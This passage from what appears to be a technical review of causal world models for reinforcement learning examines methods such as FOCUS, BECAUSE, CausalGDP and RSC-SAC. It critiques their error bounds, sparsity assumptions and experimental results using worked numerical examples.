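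FOCUS also chooses its threshold without knowing the true graph. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, divides each by its rank, and cuts at the largest jump between neighbours. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.40 and 0.90 become 0.001, 0.001, 0.133 and 0.225. The largest jump comes after the second value, so FOCUS keeps two edges. Without the division, the largest jump would be between 0.40 and 0.90, and FOCUS would keep a third edge with very weak evidence.

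The dynamics model then predicts each variable only from its inferred parents. FOCUS passes this model to MOPO, an existing offline algorithm that trains a policy on simulated experience and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain.

### What the error bound assumes

Zhu and colleagues also analyse how much a spurious input can hurt. In their simplest case, a variable y equals b·x plus noise, and in the training data a spurious variable z is close to g·x. The weights b − λg on x and λ on z then fit the data equally well for any λ. This is the problem of the lever and the gauge, where b and g are both 1. Zhu and colleagues assume that training penalises large weights, with a standard formula for the strength of the penalty, which gives

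λ = b·g / (b² + g² + 1 + v·(1 + 1/b²))

Here v is the variance of z that x does not explain, divided by the variance of x. If the gauge follows the lever almost exactly, v is close to 0 and λ is about 1/3. If v = 1, λ falls to 1/5, so a tighter correlation puts more weight on the spurious input. The average prediction error is at most

X · |λ| · (|g| + 1) + e

where X is the largest value of any input and e is the largest noise. With the lever at 1 and the gauge knocked to 3, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 predict 1.67 instead of 1. The error of 0.67 is well within the bound, which is 3 × 1/3 × 2 = 2 when there is no noise.

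A second theorem extends this to policies. The difference between a policy's value in the model and its true value is at most

[2√2 · R / (1 − γ)²] · √ε + [γ · R · S / (2(1 − γ)²)] · [n · e + (1 + g) · λ · (number of spurious inputs)]

R and S are the largest reward and state value, γ is the discount factor, and n is the number of state variables. The symbols g and λ now stand for their largest values over all variables. The quantity ε limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. Removing every spurious input eliminates the last term but leaves the first unchanged.

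That first term makes the bound very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100, while the first term is about 28,000 × √ε. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00001, which requires the new policy to be almost identical to the old one. The theorem also assumes linear dynamics, bounded values and a known causal graph. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a known graph is a limitation, since FOCUS has to learn the graph from data. The theorem gives a reason to remove spurious inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that FOCUS will find a good policy.

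### How FOCUS performed

In the first test environment, a toy car steers towards a destination. The state lists the car's direction, speed, position and the two components of its velocity. If the car always drives at speed 5 in the recorded data, a sideways velocity of 3 implies a forward velocity of 4 or −4. The sideways velocity therefore helps to predict forward motion without affecting it.

FOCUS classified 99.3% of the edges correctly, averaged over five runs. Accuracy fell to 62% with a linear test and to 65% when the tests also held the other next-step variables fixed. LNCM, a graph-learning method, reached 52% because it gave nearly every edge a probability of about one half. LNCM was designed for data with interventions, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about methods built for fixed data.

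Zhu and colleagues then compared policies trained on three kinds of dataset. "Random" data come from random actions, and "medium" data come from one fixed, partly trained policy. "Replay" data contain everything recorded while that policy was training, so they are the most varied. The table gives the average return (higher is better).

| Dataset | FOCUS | MOPO with a dense model | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
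| Car, random | 68.1 | −30.3 | 9.9 |
| Car, medium | −58.9 | −50.1 | −5.4 |
| Car, replay | 86.2 | 46.2 | 11.4 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 | 43.4 | 16.3 |

The pendulum results fit the theory, because FOCUS's advantage over MOPO is largest on the narrowest data and smallest on the most varied. Its lead on the replay data is within the variation between runs. On the car's medium data, however, all three methods failed, even though spurious correlations should be strongest there. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a causal model can also fail on extremely biased data. When they added replay data to the medium data, FOCUS needed less replay data than MOPO to perform well.

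The pendulum was the only task from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. In most MuJoCo tasks, one recorded step covers many simulated ones, so nearly every variable affects every other between records. The true graph is then dense, and FOCUS becomes ordinary MOPO. In the peer-reviewed version, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) also claim better results than other causal offline methods.

### BECAUSE: a graph between learned features

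*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts from objective mismatch, where a model with lower prediction error doesn't always lead to a better policy. The paper attributes this to two hidden confounders. One affects the behaviour policy's choices and so links states to actions. The other is part of the environment and links the current state and action to the next state.

Their model writes the transition probability as

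T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ · M · μ(s′)

The network φ turns the current state and action into a list of features, and μ does the same for the next state. The form is called bilinear because it is linear in each list. M is a table of weights between the two lists, and a zero in row i and column j means that current feature i does not affect next feature j. M acts as a dynamics graph between features. Each feature may mix several named variables, so a zero in M does not show, for example, that the wipers have no effect on the car's speed.

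Training starts with every entry of M switched on. It then alternates between improving the features and testing each entry for conditional independence given the other current features. A p-value threshold controls how many entries stay on. Lin and colleagues assume that the same graph holds in training and testing, so the method does not cover new environments with additional causal influences.

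To remove the behaviour policy's confounding, they average the tables estimated from different batches of data, weighting each by the probability that the behaviour policy would take the recorded action. For a hidden variable u and behaviour policy π, their formula is

T(s′ | s, a) = average over u of [T(s′ | s, a, u) · π(a | s, u)] / average over u of π(a | s, u)

But applying this formula to the hidden rain gives (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.74, the same confounded figure as the raw data. The correct answer, 0.5, is the unweighted average of 0.8 and 0.2. If the confounders behind the action and the transition are independent, the weights cancel and the formula leaves the estimate unchanged. As published, the reweighting doesn't remove this kind of confounding, so the method's gains probably come from its other parts.

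### Planning with a penalty for unfamiliar transitions

One of those parts is an energy-based model like CBM's, except that a high score marks an unfamiliar transition. Its familiar training examples are transitions predicted by the dynamics model, and its unfamiliar ones combine features from different recorded transitions. Lin and colleagues found that training converged faster with these combinations than with random examples.

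The planner subtracts the score from the reward at every step, so the agent prefers actions whose results resemble the data. This penalty protects against gaps in the data but not against hidden confounders. In the rain example, rows with the wipers on are common, so the penalty would be low even though the model is wrong about them.

A theorem bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The bound shrinks with 1/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain each state-action pair that the best policy would visit. If any of these pairs is missing from the data, the theorem gives no guarantee. The proof doesn't support Lin and colleagues' further claim that a sparser M tightens the bound. That claim relies on the bound using the smaller of two error terms, but the last step of the proof adds them, and the sum can't be smaller than either. The argument supports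 only the larger term, which may grow with the square root of the number of states, however sparse M is.

### How BECAUSE performed

The experiments used three environments, each with a familiar test and a shifted one:

- In Lift, a robot arm lifts a cube of a given colour. Colour and position are correlated in training, and the correlation changes in the shifted test.
- In Unlock, an agent in a grid world fetches a key and opens doors, and the number of doors changes.
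- In Crash, the agent has to cause a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, a way of generating dangerous scenarios, and the number of pedestrians changes.

Random, medium and expert behaviour policies collected the data in each of the three environments, with 200 episodes per dataset in Unlock and 1,000 in the other two. This gave nine familiar tasks and nine shifted ones. The ten baselines included MOPO, CDL, Denoised MDPs and IFactor. The last three were designed for agents that can collect their own data, so Lin and colleagues used only their model-learning objectives. BECAUSE had the highest success rate on eight of the nine tasks in each group.

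The method was also tested with parts removed. The table gives average success rates, and the last column shows how much of the success rate in familiar conditions was lost when conditions shifted.

| Version | Familiar tasks | Shifted tasks | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BECAUSE | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 64.4% | 32.4% | 50% |
| Every entry of M switched on | 57.9% | 33.2% | 43% |
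| M estimated once, without updates | 39.3% | 25.2% | 36% |

Learning a sparse M raised success on both kinds of task, but the method lost about the same share of its success under shift with or without it. The sparse table therefore seems to have made the agent better overall rather than specifically more robust. The uncertainty penalty did more to limit the relative loss. An M estimated only once performed worse than a fully connected one, so a poor graph can be worse than no graph.

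BECAUSE also beat MOPO at every dataset size tested, and its lead grew as the number of confounders increased up to eightfold. In a version of Unlock with camera images, BECAUSE reached 62.0% on familiar tasks and 71.6% on shifted ones with medium data, compared with 30.2% and 15.4% for IFactor. With random data, no method exceeded 16%. BECAUSE's higher score on shifted tasks suggests that changing the number of doors did not make Unlock harder for it.

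Lin and colleagues checked the claim about objective mismatch by comparing the model's prediction error in successful and failed episodes of Unlock. Low error was a better sign of success for BECAUSE than for MOPO, whose failures included trying to open a door without the key.

### CausalGDP and unvalidated edges

*CausalGDP* gets its soft masks from the graph-learning algorithm NOTEARS and uses the graph to choose actions directly. Its policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. At each correction, the masked dynamics model pushes the action in the direction that makes a high reward more likely. The method learns its first graph from a fixed dataset but keeps updating it while the agent acts, so it is only partly offline.

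On six maze-navigation tasks, CausalGDP averaged 190.0, compared with 185.7 for Diffusion-QL, a similar policy without a graph. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, CausalGDP averaged 70.8 and Diffusion-QL 69.6. Diffusion-QL scored higher on some individual tasks, and its scores came from earlier publications, so small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

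The reported experiments do not compare the learned edges with a true graph. The paper instead varies the source of the graph and measures the scores:

| Maze | NOTEARS | DirectLiNGAM | Graph learned with added noise | Diffusion-QL (no graph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 165.4 | 163.1 | 137.5 | 159.3 |
| Medium | 175.3 | 177.0 | 158.3 | 174.2 |
| Large | 266.2 | 263.7 | 228.3 | 252.9 |

The loss from a noisy graph, described in the paper as slight, was 10% to 17% and left the agent below Diffusion-QL on all three mazes. The graph therefore affects behaviour, but the similar scores with NOTEARS and DirectLiNGAM do not show that either found the right edges, since both could make the same mistakes. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear relationships, as does the original form of NOTEARS, and FOCUS's accuracy fell from 99% to 62% with a linear test. The paper's performance theorem does not show that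 the graph is correct either, because it limits how much guidance can change the policy's performance, for better or worse, whether or not the graph is correct.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) does compare recovered graphs with a true one, for Tic-Tac-Toe. It tests PC, a standard causal discovery algorithm, against PCMCI, a version for time series. PCMCI did better, and its error fell quickly even with 100 recorded games when players made a random move 25% of the time. Accuracy depended on the share of random moves as well as the number of games. The main measure compares the eigenvalues of the recovered and true graphs, which can match even when the edges connect different variables.

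### What a fixed dataset cannot settle

Random actions matter because, under a fully predictable behaviour policy, the data can't separate the effects of actions from the effects of the states that trigger them. If a recorded driver always brakes at a red light and never at a green one, the light and the brake predict each other perfectly, and independence tests would drop both as causes of the car's speed. An online agent could try braking at a green light, but an offline agent depends on the recorded driver having tried it.

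Hidden confounders are a problem even if the actions vary. In the wiper data, the car slowed down with the wipers on in 37% of all minutes, and the wipers were off in another 50%. The data don't show how often the car would have slowed down in that 50% if the wipers had been on. It could be never or always, so with the wipers forced on, the car would slow down in between 37% and 87% of minutes. The same calculation with the wipers forced off gives 13% to 63%. Switching the wipers on could therefore lower the chance of slowing down by as much as 26 percentage points or raise it by as much as 74, so the data don't determine even the direction of the effect.

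Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounding makes the graph impossible to identify without interventions or further assumptions. Researchers usually assume that the dataset records everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, and that each relevant action sometimes occurred in each relevant state. If the dataset recorded the rain, an agent could compare rows with the same weather and find that the wipers make no difference. Researchers can also assume a limit on how strongly a hidden variable can act, which narrows the range of possible effects. Delphic, one of the BECAUSE baselines, separates the uncertainty caused by hidden confounders from other kinds, so that an agent can be cautious even about common actions. It is impossible to tell from fixed data alone which of these assumptions is true.

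## Two assumptions examined: sparse dynamics and variables given in advance

Most of these methods assume that the dynamics are sparse, meaning that each variable has few parents, and that the agent starts with the right state variables. Researchers can check both assumptions, whereas recorded data can't rule out hidden confounders. In a simulator, they can test sparsity directly because the code contains the true dynamics.

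### How sparse eight robot tasks are

*Dynamic Sparsity* tested eight tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a widely used collection of simulated robots. The study trained an agent on each task, added noise to its actions for variety and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. At every step it computed the simulator's Jacobian (the table of partial derivatives with respect to the state and the action), whereas ELDEN computes the Jacobian of a learned model.

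If an edge is missing from the global graph, its entry in the Jacobian is zero at every step. The team therefore counted the entries whose magnitude stayed below 10⁻¹² throughout the recordings.

| Task | State variables | State entries | Entries that stayed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Cartpole balance | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Finger spin | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Finger turn | 6 | 36 | 0 |
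| Cheetah run | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Walker run | 18 | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 256 | 30 (11.72%) |
| Reacher | 4 | 16 | 3 (18.75%) |

No action entry stayed at zero in any task, so every component of the action affected every state variable at least some of the time. Across the eight tasks, 67 of the 1,072 state entries (about 6%) stayed at zero, so even a perfect global mask would remove very little from a dense model.

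The counts can be explained by coordinates that affect only their own next value. A running robot's distance along the track is one such coordinate, which gives 17 zeros for a robot with 18 variables. The swimmer moves in a plane and so has two, which gives 2 × 15 = 30. The reacher is an arm with two joints, and changing the angle of the first only turns the whole arm, which gives 3. The cart's position on its rail looks like another such coordinate, but it produced no constant zeros, perhaps because the cart sometimes reached the end of the rail. Everything else in these robots is densely connected, since a torque at one joint also accelerates the links attached to it.

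### Sparsity that comes and goes

Many entries were zero only part of the time. In the finger tasks, a robot finger pushes an object that turns on a hinge, and more entries were zero while the object spun freely than while the finger was touching it. In the ball-in-cup task, where a string ties a ball to a cup, more entries were zero when the string was slack than when it was taut or the ball lay in the cup. For the running robots, the number of zeros varied with the gait, probably because it depends on whether a foot is on the ground.

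CoDA, FCDL and SPARTAN rely on this kind of local sparsity. The share of zeros also took only a few distinct values in each task. This suits FCDL's codebook, although two different graphs can have the same share of zeros.

The changes were abrupt and fairly infrequent, with most entries staying zero or staying nonzero for several steps before switching. In the reacher task, where the arm touches nothing, no entry ever switched. FCDL and SPARTAN do not use this regularity, because they determine each graph from the current situation without regard to the previous graph. Some other methods penalise a model for switching often between kinds of dynamics. The Innsbruck team suggests using the average length of these unbroken runs as a starting point for setting such a penalty.

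The team also tested whether an ordinary network would learn the sparsity on its own. They trained a network with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state and counted derivatives below 10⁻⁶ as zeros. The trained network had more zeros than an untrained one but far fewer than the simulator. Even when the training objective included the true Jacobian, which a real agent would not have, the share of zeros remained orders of magnitude too low. Penalising all the derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions. Penalising only the entries that should have been zero did not hurt the predictions.

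A cutoff of 10⁻⁶ is strict for a smooth network, whose derivatives are seldom that small even when an input hardly matters. Suppose a prediction has a derivative of 0.0001 with respect to an irrelevant input. Moving that input by one unit changes the prediction by only 0.0001, but moving it by 1,000 units, as CDL's main test in the chemical environment does, causes an error of 0.1 if the network extrapolates linearly. The team expects the surplus connections to hurt generalization, but measured prediction error only on held-out steps from the same recordings, where such small effects would hardly show.

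### What the audit can and can't establish

A missing edge always gives a zero derivative, but a derivative that is zero at some states does not prove that an edge is missing. For example, the derivative of y = x² is zero at x = 0, although x affects y. The derivative must be zero everywhere to prove that there is no edge, and the team checked only the states that trained agents visited. More varied data could turn some of the 67 constant zeros into nonzero entries but could not create new constant zeros, so the true global graphs may be even denser than the table suggests.

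The cutoff of 10⁻¹² biases the count the other way. An influence of 10⁻⁹ counts as an edge, though no learning method could detect it and no agent would need it. A researcher interested in which edges matter for prediction would choose a higher cutoff and probably find more sparsity. The restriction to trained agents also affects the local results, because an agent that seldom touches the object would spend more of its time in the sparse situations.

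The audit's main limitation is its choice of tasks. Each task has a single robot, in some cases with one object, and much of the density comes from the robot's own joints. Methods such as CDL target scenes with many objects. In CDL's manipulation task, about three quarters of the candidate edges are absent, partly because the markers are untouchable and the cube is fixed. The Innsbruck team mentions this task as an example of testing sparsity only under controlled conditions. The audit is therefore good evidence against assuming global sparsity for jointed robots, but weaker evidence about scenes with many objects.

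### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Whether a system is sparse also depends on the variables that describe it. Take two variables that shrink independently, one by a factor of 0.9 per step and the other by 0.5:

x′ = 0.9x

y′ = 0.5y

The graph has two edges, one from each variable to itself. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new variables are u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Substituting gives

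u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v

v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v

The graph now has all four possible edges, although the system has not changed. The 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and the 0.2 is half their difference. CDL would correctly find two edges in the first description and four in the second.

Prediction error doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because each converts exactly into the other. If x and y have independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the noise in u and v is also independent, so both descriptions satisfy CDL's assumption that the next values are independent given the current state and action.

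A method could instead prefer the description with fewer edges, which here would recover x and y. But if both variables are multiplied by 0.9 at each step, then u′ = 0.9u and v′ = 0.9v, and the rotated version is just as sparse. The preference can also choose the wrong variables. Suppose u and v are the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, measured relative to the air outside. At each step, each room keeps 70% of its own excess heat and gains 20% of its neighbour's. The sum and difference of the temperatures then evolve independently and need only two edges, so the method would prefer them, even though a heater acts on the temperature of a single room.

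The agent's actions can help choose between the two sets of variables. With a heater in each room, the room temperatures need four edges among themselves and two from the heaters. The sum and the difference need two edges among themselves and four from the heaters, since each heater changes both. Both totals are six, so the room temperatures are sparser only if we count just the effects of actions.

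In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) aim to recover the variables that an agent can control from images. They assume that the agent can do nothing, and compare the probability of the next image after an action with its probability after doing nothing. Variables that the action doesn't affect contribute the same factor to both probabilities. These factors cancel in the ratio, which therefore depends only on the variable that the action changed. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the controllable variables if the learned solution is sparse in this sense, and they conjecture that their training objective encourages such a solution.

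The method only partly recovered the true variables in DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must fetch a key to open a door. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the learned variables predicted their matching true variables with an average score of 0.57. The best non-matching learned variable scored 0.25 on average, where a clean separation would give a value near 0. The method did not recover the door's vertical position, because no action moves the door. The agent still needs that position to reach the door, so it is what CDL calls action-relevant.

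### Redundant variables

The rotated variables contain the same information as the originals, without repetition. Listing the same information twice causes a different problem, because it breaks the assumptions behind CDL's test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for a state that lists both a robot arm's joint angles and its hand position.

Suppose an arm has one link of length 1 and a joint angle θ between −90 and 90 degrees. The height of the hand is h = sin θ, and an action a turns the joint, so θ′ = θ + a. As with the lever and the gauge, θ and h each determine the other, so neither passes CDL's test as a parent of θ′ or h′, and the inferred graph has the action as the only parent of both. If the training angles range evenly from −30 to 30 degrees and the action is zero, a model with this graph can do no better than predict an angle of 0, which is wrong by up to 30 degrees. A dense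 model predicts perfectly on the same data.

Chance events cause a second error. Suppose the motor slips, so that an arm that starts level ends at +5 or −5 degrees with equal probability. The hand then ends 0.087 above the joint if the angle is +5 degrees and 0.087 below it if the angle is −5 degrees. A model that predicts angle and hand height separately gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, including the two impossible ones in which angle and height have opposite signs.

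CDL's own manipulation task avoids redundancy by including the hand's position but not the joint angles. However, most robot arms can hold their hand in one place with the elbow in different positions. If the elbow might bump into something, these variables no longer describe the full state, which violates another of CDL's assumptions. When a person knows the formula linking the joint angles to the hand's position, it is better to keep the angles in the model and calculate the hand's position from the predicted angles. An agent that has to learn its variables from images does not have such a formula.

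### What sparsity can reveal about hidden quantities

The audit and the rotation example are connected because a method that uses sparsity to choose the right variables needs the true system to be sparse. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) works out how sparse the system must be for a related problem, in which the state variables are assumed to be given and the task is to learn the system's hidden parameters, such as masses and damping, from recorded trajectories.

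Suppose that one parameter affects only the first state variable and another affects only the second. A model that learned half their sum and half their difference would need four edges instead of two, so limiting the number of edges favours learning the parameters separately. If every parameter affects every variable, any mixture has the same full graph and the limit doesn't help separate them. By their criterion, a parameter can be separated from the others if no other parameter influences all the variables that it influences.

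Local graphs relax this condition. For example, if several balls with unknown masses are on a table and any two can collide, every mass affects every ball in the global graph, so the criterion fails. But each collision involves only the masses of the two balls that collide. Mass 1 is the only mass common to a collision between balls 1 and 2 and one between balls 1 and 3, which is enough to separate it. If balls 1 and 2 only hit each other, their masses stay mixed.

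Baumgartner and colleagues tested this in four simulated systems with eight random seeds each. In two systems, the global graph met the criterion, and both a model with a learned global graph and one based on SPARTAN recovered the parameters almost perfectly. The other two needed local graphs, and only the SPARTAN version did so consistently there, although a plain transformer also did well with the colliding balls. All the models predicted about equally well, so prediction error again did not identify the better representation. For jointed robots, where the audit found little global sparsity, local graphs look more promising as a source of such information. However, the theory requires knowing the number of parameters in advance, and the researchers haven't tested whether the recovered parameters help an agent.

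### Learning variables from images

Recovering variables from pixels is unreliable even in a simple physical system. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a tunnel with a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Three brightness levels and two filter angles determine each image. An ordinary network trained with the true settings could predict them from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

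They then tested three methods, each from a different family, that try to recover such settings without being told them, and none did so consistently. One method's learned variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, and its graph changed greatly from one random seed to the next. The likely cause was camera and light noise, which the simulated images lacked. Another method failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs came from a sensor that measured an angle almost exactly. The tests involved no agent, but learning a world model from camera images involves the same task.

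FIOC-WM, the method in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, makes the problem easier by starting from large pretrained image networks. It groups their output into one vector per object, then splits each vector into a part that stays constant, such as colour and shape, and a part that changes, such as position and velocity. A linear readout recovered these properties better from FIOC-WM's representation than from the pretrained features. Grouping by object made position and velocity easier to recover but colour and shape harder, and the split reversed that loss.

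The clearest evidence that its learned graph matters comes from Libero, a set of household robot tasks. Replacing the graph with one in which every object always affects every other gave the following success rates:

| Version | Familiar tasks | New combinations of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| FIOC-WM | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Every object connected | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| No split into constant and changing parts | 0.77 | 0.64 |

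The learned graph added 18 percentage points in both columns. Both versions lost 11 points on the new combinations, so, as with BECAUSE, the graph made the agent better overall without clearly making it more robust. When a simulated arm had to push and switch objects with new attributes, FIOC-WM succeeded less often (91%) than TD-MPC2 (95%), a world model without object structure. FIOC-WM relies on a pretrained model to find the objects and mostly generalizes to categories of object it has seen.

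Dividing image features into groups can also help when the dynamics are dense. The image-based CausalDreamer of Jha and colleagues, which sorts features by control and reward, was tested on two of the tasks in the audit. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, it scored 0.24 on the finger-turning task, compared with 0.07 for the original model, and 0.17 on ball in cup, compared with 0.12. With a changed background, it scored 0.32 on finger turning and 0.18 on ball in cup, while the original model scored 0.09 on both. Sparse dynamics can't explain these gains, because the audit found no constant zeros in either task and CausalDreamer's dynamics model gives the action to all four feature groups. The benefit probably comes from separating the background. When the layout of a maze changed instead, CausalDreamer did worse than the original model in all three tests, and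 in four new environments neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. Each score comes from 20 episodes, without significance tests.

### Given and learned variables compared

FIOC-WM's tests include no agent that was given the true variables, so they don't show how much performance an agent loses by having to learn them. Ke and colleagues' image experiments and ECL's pixel tasks also lack this comparison.

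*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) makes a direct comparison, though in artificial systems and without images. Each system has 10 or 20 variables that affect each other through a known sparse graph, and an action sets one or two of them to chosen values. An agent predicts three steps ahead for each of six possible actions, rejects any predicted to push a certain variable past a safety limit, and takes the best of the rest or does nothing. The score measures unsafe choices, from 0 for an agent that plans with the true system (without its noise) to 1 for one that predicts no change.

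One model learns a sparsity mask over the given variables. A second uses the same design but first converts the observations into the same number of learned variables. It applies an action on variable 3, for example, to learned variable 3. A third also learns its variables but predicts with a dense network that receives the action as an ordinary input. Each training action targeted only one variable.

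| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given variables, sparse graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Given variables, no sparsity penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Learned variables, sparse graph | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Learned variables, dense network | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

With the given variables, the model recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs on the 10-variable systems. On the 20-variable systems it missed two to four of about 60 edges and added none. With learned variables, the same design did much worse than the dense network. Training does not force learned variable 3 to correspond to real variable 3, so the model could apply an action to the wrong quantity. The dense network does not assume this correspondence and can learn what each action does.

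Madapathi checked this explanation by predicting the next observation without the action and then overwriting the variables that the action sets. This reduced the score of the sparse model with learned variables from 0.68 to 0.34 on the smaller systems, closing most of the gap to the model with given variables. On the larger systems the score only fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so errors in the learned dynamics also mattered there.

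On the 10-variable systems with single actions, the sparsity penalty improved the score by 0.06, while having the right variables improved it by 0.43. The gain from sparsity is small compared with the variation between systems, and the sparse model's lead over the best dense baseline was no larger than the noise. The systems were also built with the sparse, step-by-step structure that the model assumes, which favours it. The preprint replaces an earlier version whose model had learned an empty graph, and Madapathi withdraws that version's claim of a 36-fold safety improvement. The gap between given and learned variables may well be larger with camera images, because here the observations were the true variables plus a little noise, so an encoder could have succeeded by copying its input.

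## Comparison: do these methods make agents robust in practice?

Nearly every method covered so far starts from named state variables, and in nearly every case its creators also chose the shift they tested it on.

| Method | What it learns | What it needs in advance | Shift tested | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | one global graph | named variables, a threshold | extreme values in variables that don't affect the predicted ones | its creators; FCDL's creators reran it |
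| CBM | a global graph and the reward's ancestors | named variables | noise in place of irrelevant variables | its creators |
| CoDA, MoCoDA | local masks; MoCoDA also a dynamics model | named variables; hand-written masks in the robot tasks | combinations missing from the data | their creators; CAIAC's creators reimplemented CoDA |
| CAIAC | which objects the action can affect | named variables, some random-action data | objects in new arrangements | its creators |
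| FCDL | up to 16 local graphs | named variables | noise in inputs that don't matter in the current situation | its creators |
| SPARTAN | a local graph for each step | a scene divided into objects | removed objects, changed physics | its creators |
| CAI, ELDEN | where actions or objects have influence | named variables | none (the tests measured learning speed) | their creators |
| CDHRL, COInS, SkiLD | subgoals or skills | named variables | new layouts, rewards or tasks (COInS, SkiLD) | their creators; DECHRL's creators retested CDHRL |
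| AdaRL | shared masks and a change vector | several source environments, a few samples from the new one | gravity, mass, colour, image size | its creators |
| FOCUS | a global graph | named variables, a fixed dataset | new behaviour in the same environment | its creators |
| BECAUSE | a sparse table between learned features | a fixed dataset | changed correlations, more or fewer doors and pedestrians | its creators |

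In most rows of the table, the shift alters inputs that a correct model does not use, or combines familiar values in new ways. Only the SPARTAN and AdaRL experiments changed the physics. Older methods usually lost when a competing team reran them, but that team had designed the test and published the result. CausalWorld could serve as an independent benchmark, but none of the methods in the table has published results on its twelve protocols.

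### When a hidden cause shifts

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces eight tasks built around one kind of shift and tests seven existing methods on them. In its example, a self-driving car sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness doesn't affect traffic, but the two are correlated because of human activity, which the car can't observe. If a special event fills the roads one night, a policy that has learned to associate darkness with empty roads may fail.

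In their formal model, the next value of each state variable depends on the current state, the action and a hidden variable c, drawn at each step. One c can affect several variables at once, like the gust that slams two doors, so the model violates CDL's assumption that the next values are independent of each other given the state and action. Because c does not directly influence the action, it doesn't distort the estimated effects of actions, unlike the unrecorded rain in the wiper example.

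The agent aims to do well under the worst distribution of c within some distance of the training distribution. Ordinary robust reinforcement learning guards against any small change to the transition probabilities, whether or not a real cause could produce it. Ding and colleagues prove that there are problems in which the ordinary robust policy falls short by at least T/8 over T steps, no matter how large a change it guards against. Each step's reward is at most 1, so this shortfall is at least an eighth of the maximum total. They constructed these problems for the proof, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

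Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, adds altered transitions to the training data of SAC:

1. It picks a recorded state and one of its variables at random.
2. It replaces the variable's value with one from another recorded state, choosing a state that differs a lot in this variable and little in the others.
3. It predicts the next state and reward with a model that learns a global graph through a sparsity penalty.

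Suppose the recorded state has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5. One candidate has 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The algorithm divides the squared difference in brightness by the sum of the squared differences in the other variables, which gives 0.49/0.01 = 49 for the first candidate and 0.64/0.49 = 1.3 for the second. It copies the brightness of the first candidate, which has the larger ratio, so the agent practises driving in heavy traffic in the dark. Unlike CoDA, RSC-SAC doesn't check whether the exchanged variable is separate from the rest, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the exchange sometimes breaks a real causal link.

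Four tasks use the driving simulator Carla and four use Robosuite, a robot-arm simulator. In "distraction" tasks, an irrelevant variable correlates with a relevant one. In "composition" tasks, two relevant variables correlate, such as the positions of a door and its handle. The table shows rewards after the correlation shifts, scaled so that plain SAC scores 1 in the training environment. The seven baselines are plain SAC, two versions that add random noise to states, ATLA (which trains against an adversary that alters the observations), two methods meant to counter misleading features, and MoCoDA.

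| Task | Type | Plain SAC | MoCoDA | Best baseline | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | distraction | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | distraction | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | distraction | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | distraction | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | composition | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | composition | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
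| Stack | composition | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | composition | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC kept most of its reward under the shift, while plain SAC lost 60% on average. Guarding against small random changes didn't help with this shift, and on some tasks it made the agent worse than plain SAC.

MoCoDA averaged 0.25 under the shift and only 0.65 in the training environment. Ding and colleagues replaced the hand-written masks used in the MoCoDA paper with an approximate learned graph, so MoCoDA's earlier success may have depended on those masks. They may also have tuned MoCoDA less carefully than their own method.

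On Behavior, RSC-SAC's reward fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the graph, and to 0.41 when the algorithm altered the state but kept the recorded next state and reward. On Crossing, it fell from 1.04 to 0.87 and 0.89 under the same two changes. Even without the graph, altered data gave much better results than plain SAC on Behavior. A sparsity penalty on SAC's own networks helped in the distraction setting but not in the composition setting, where the agent needs both correlated variables.

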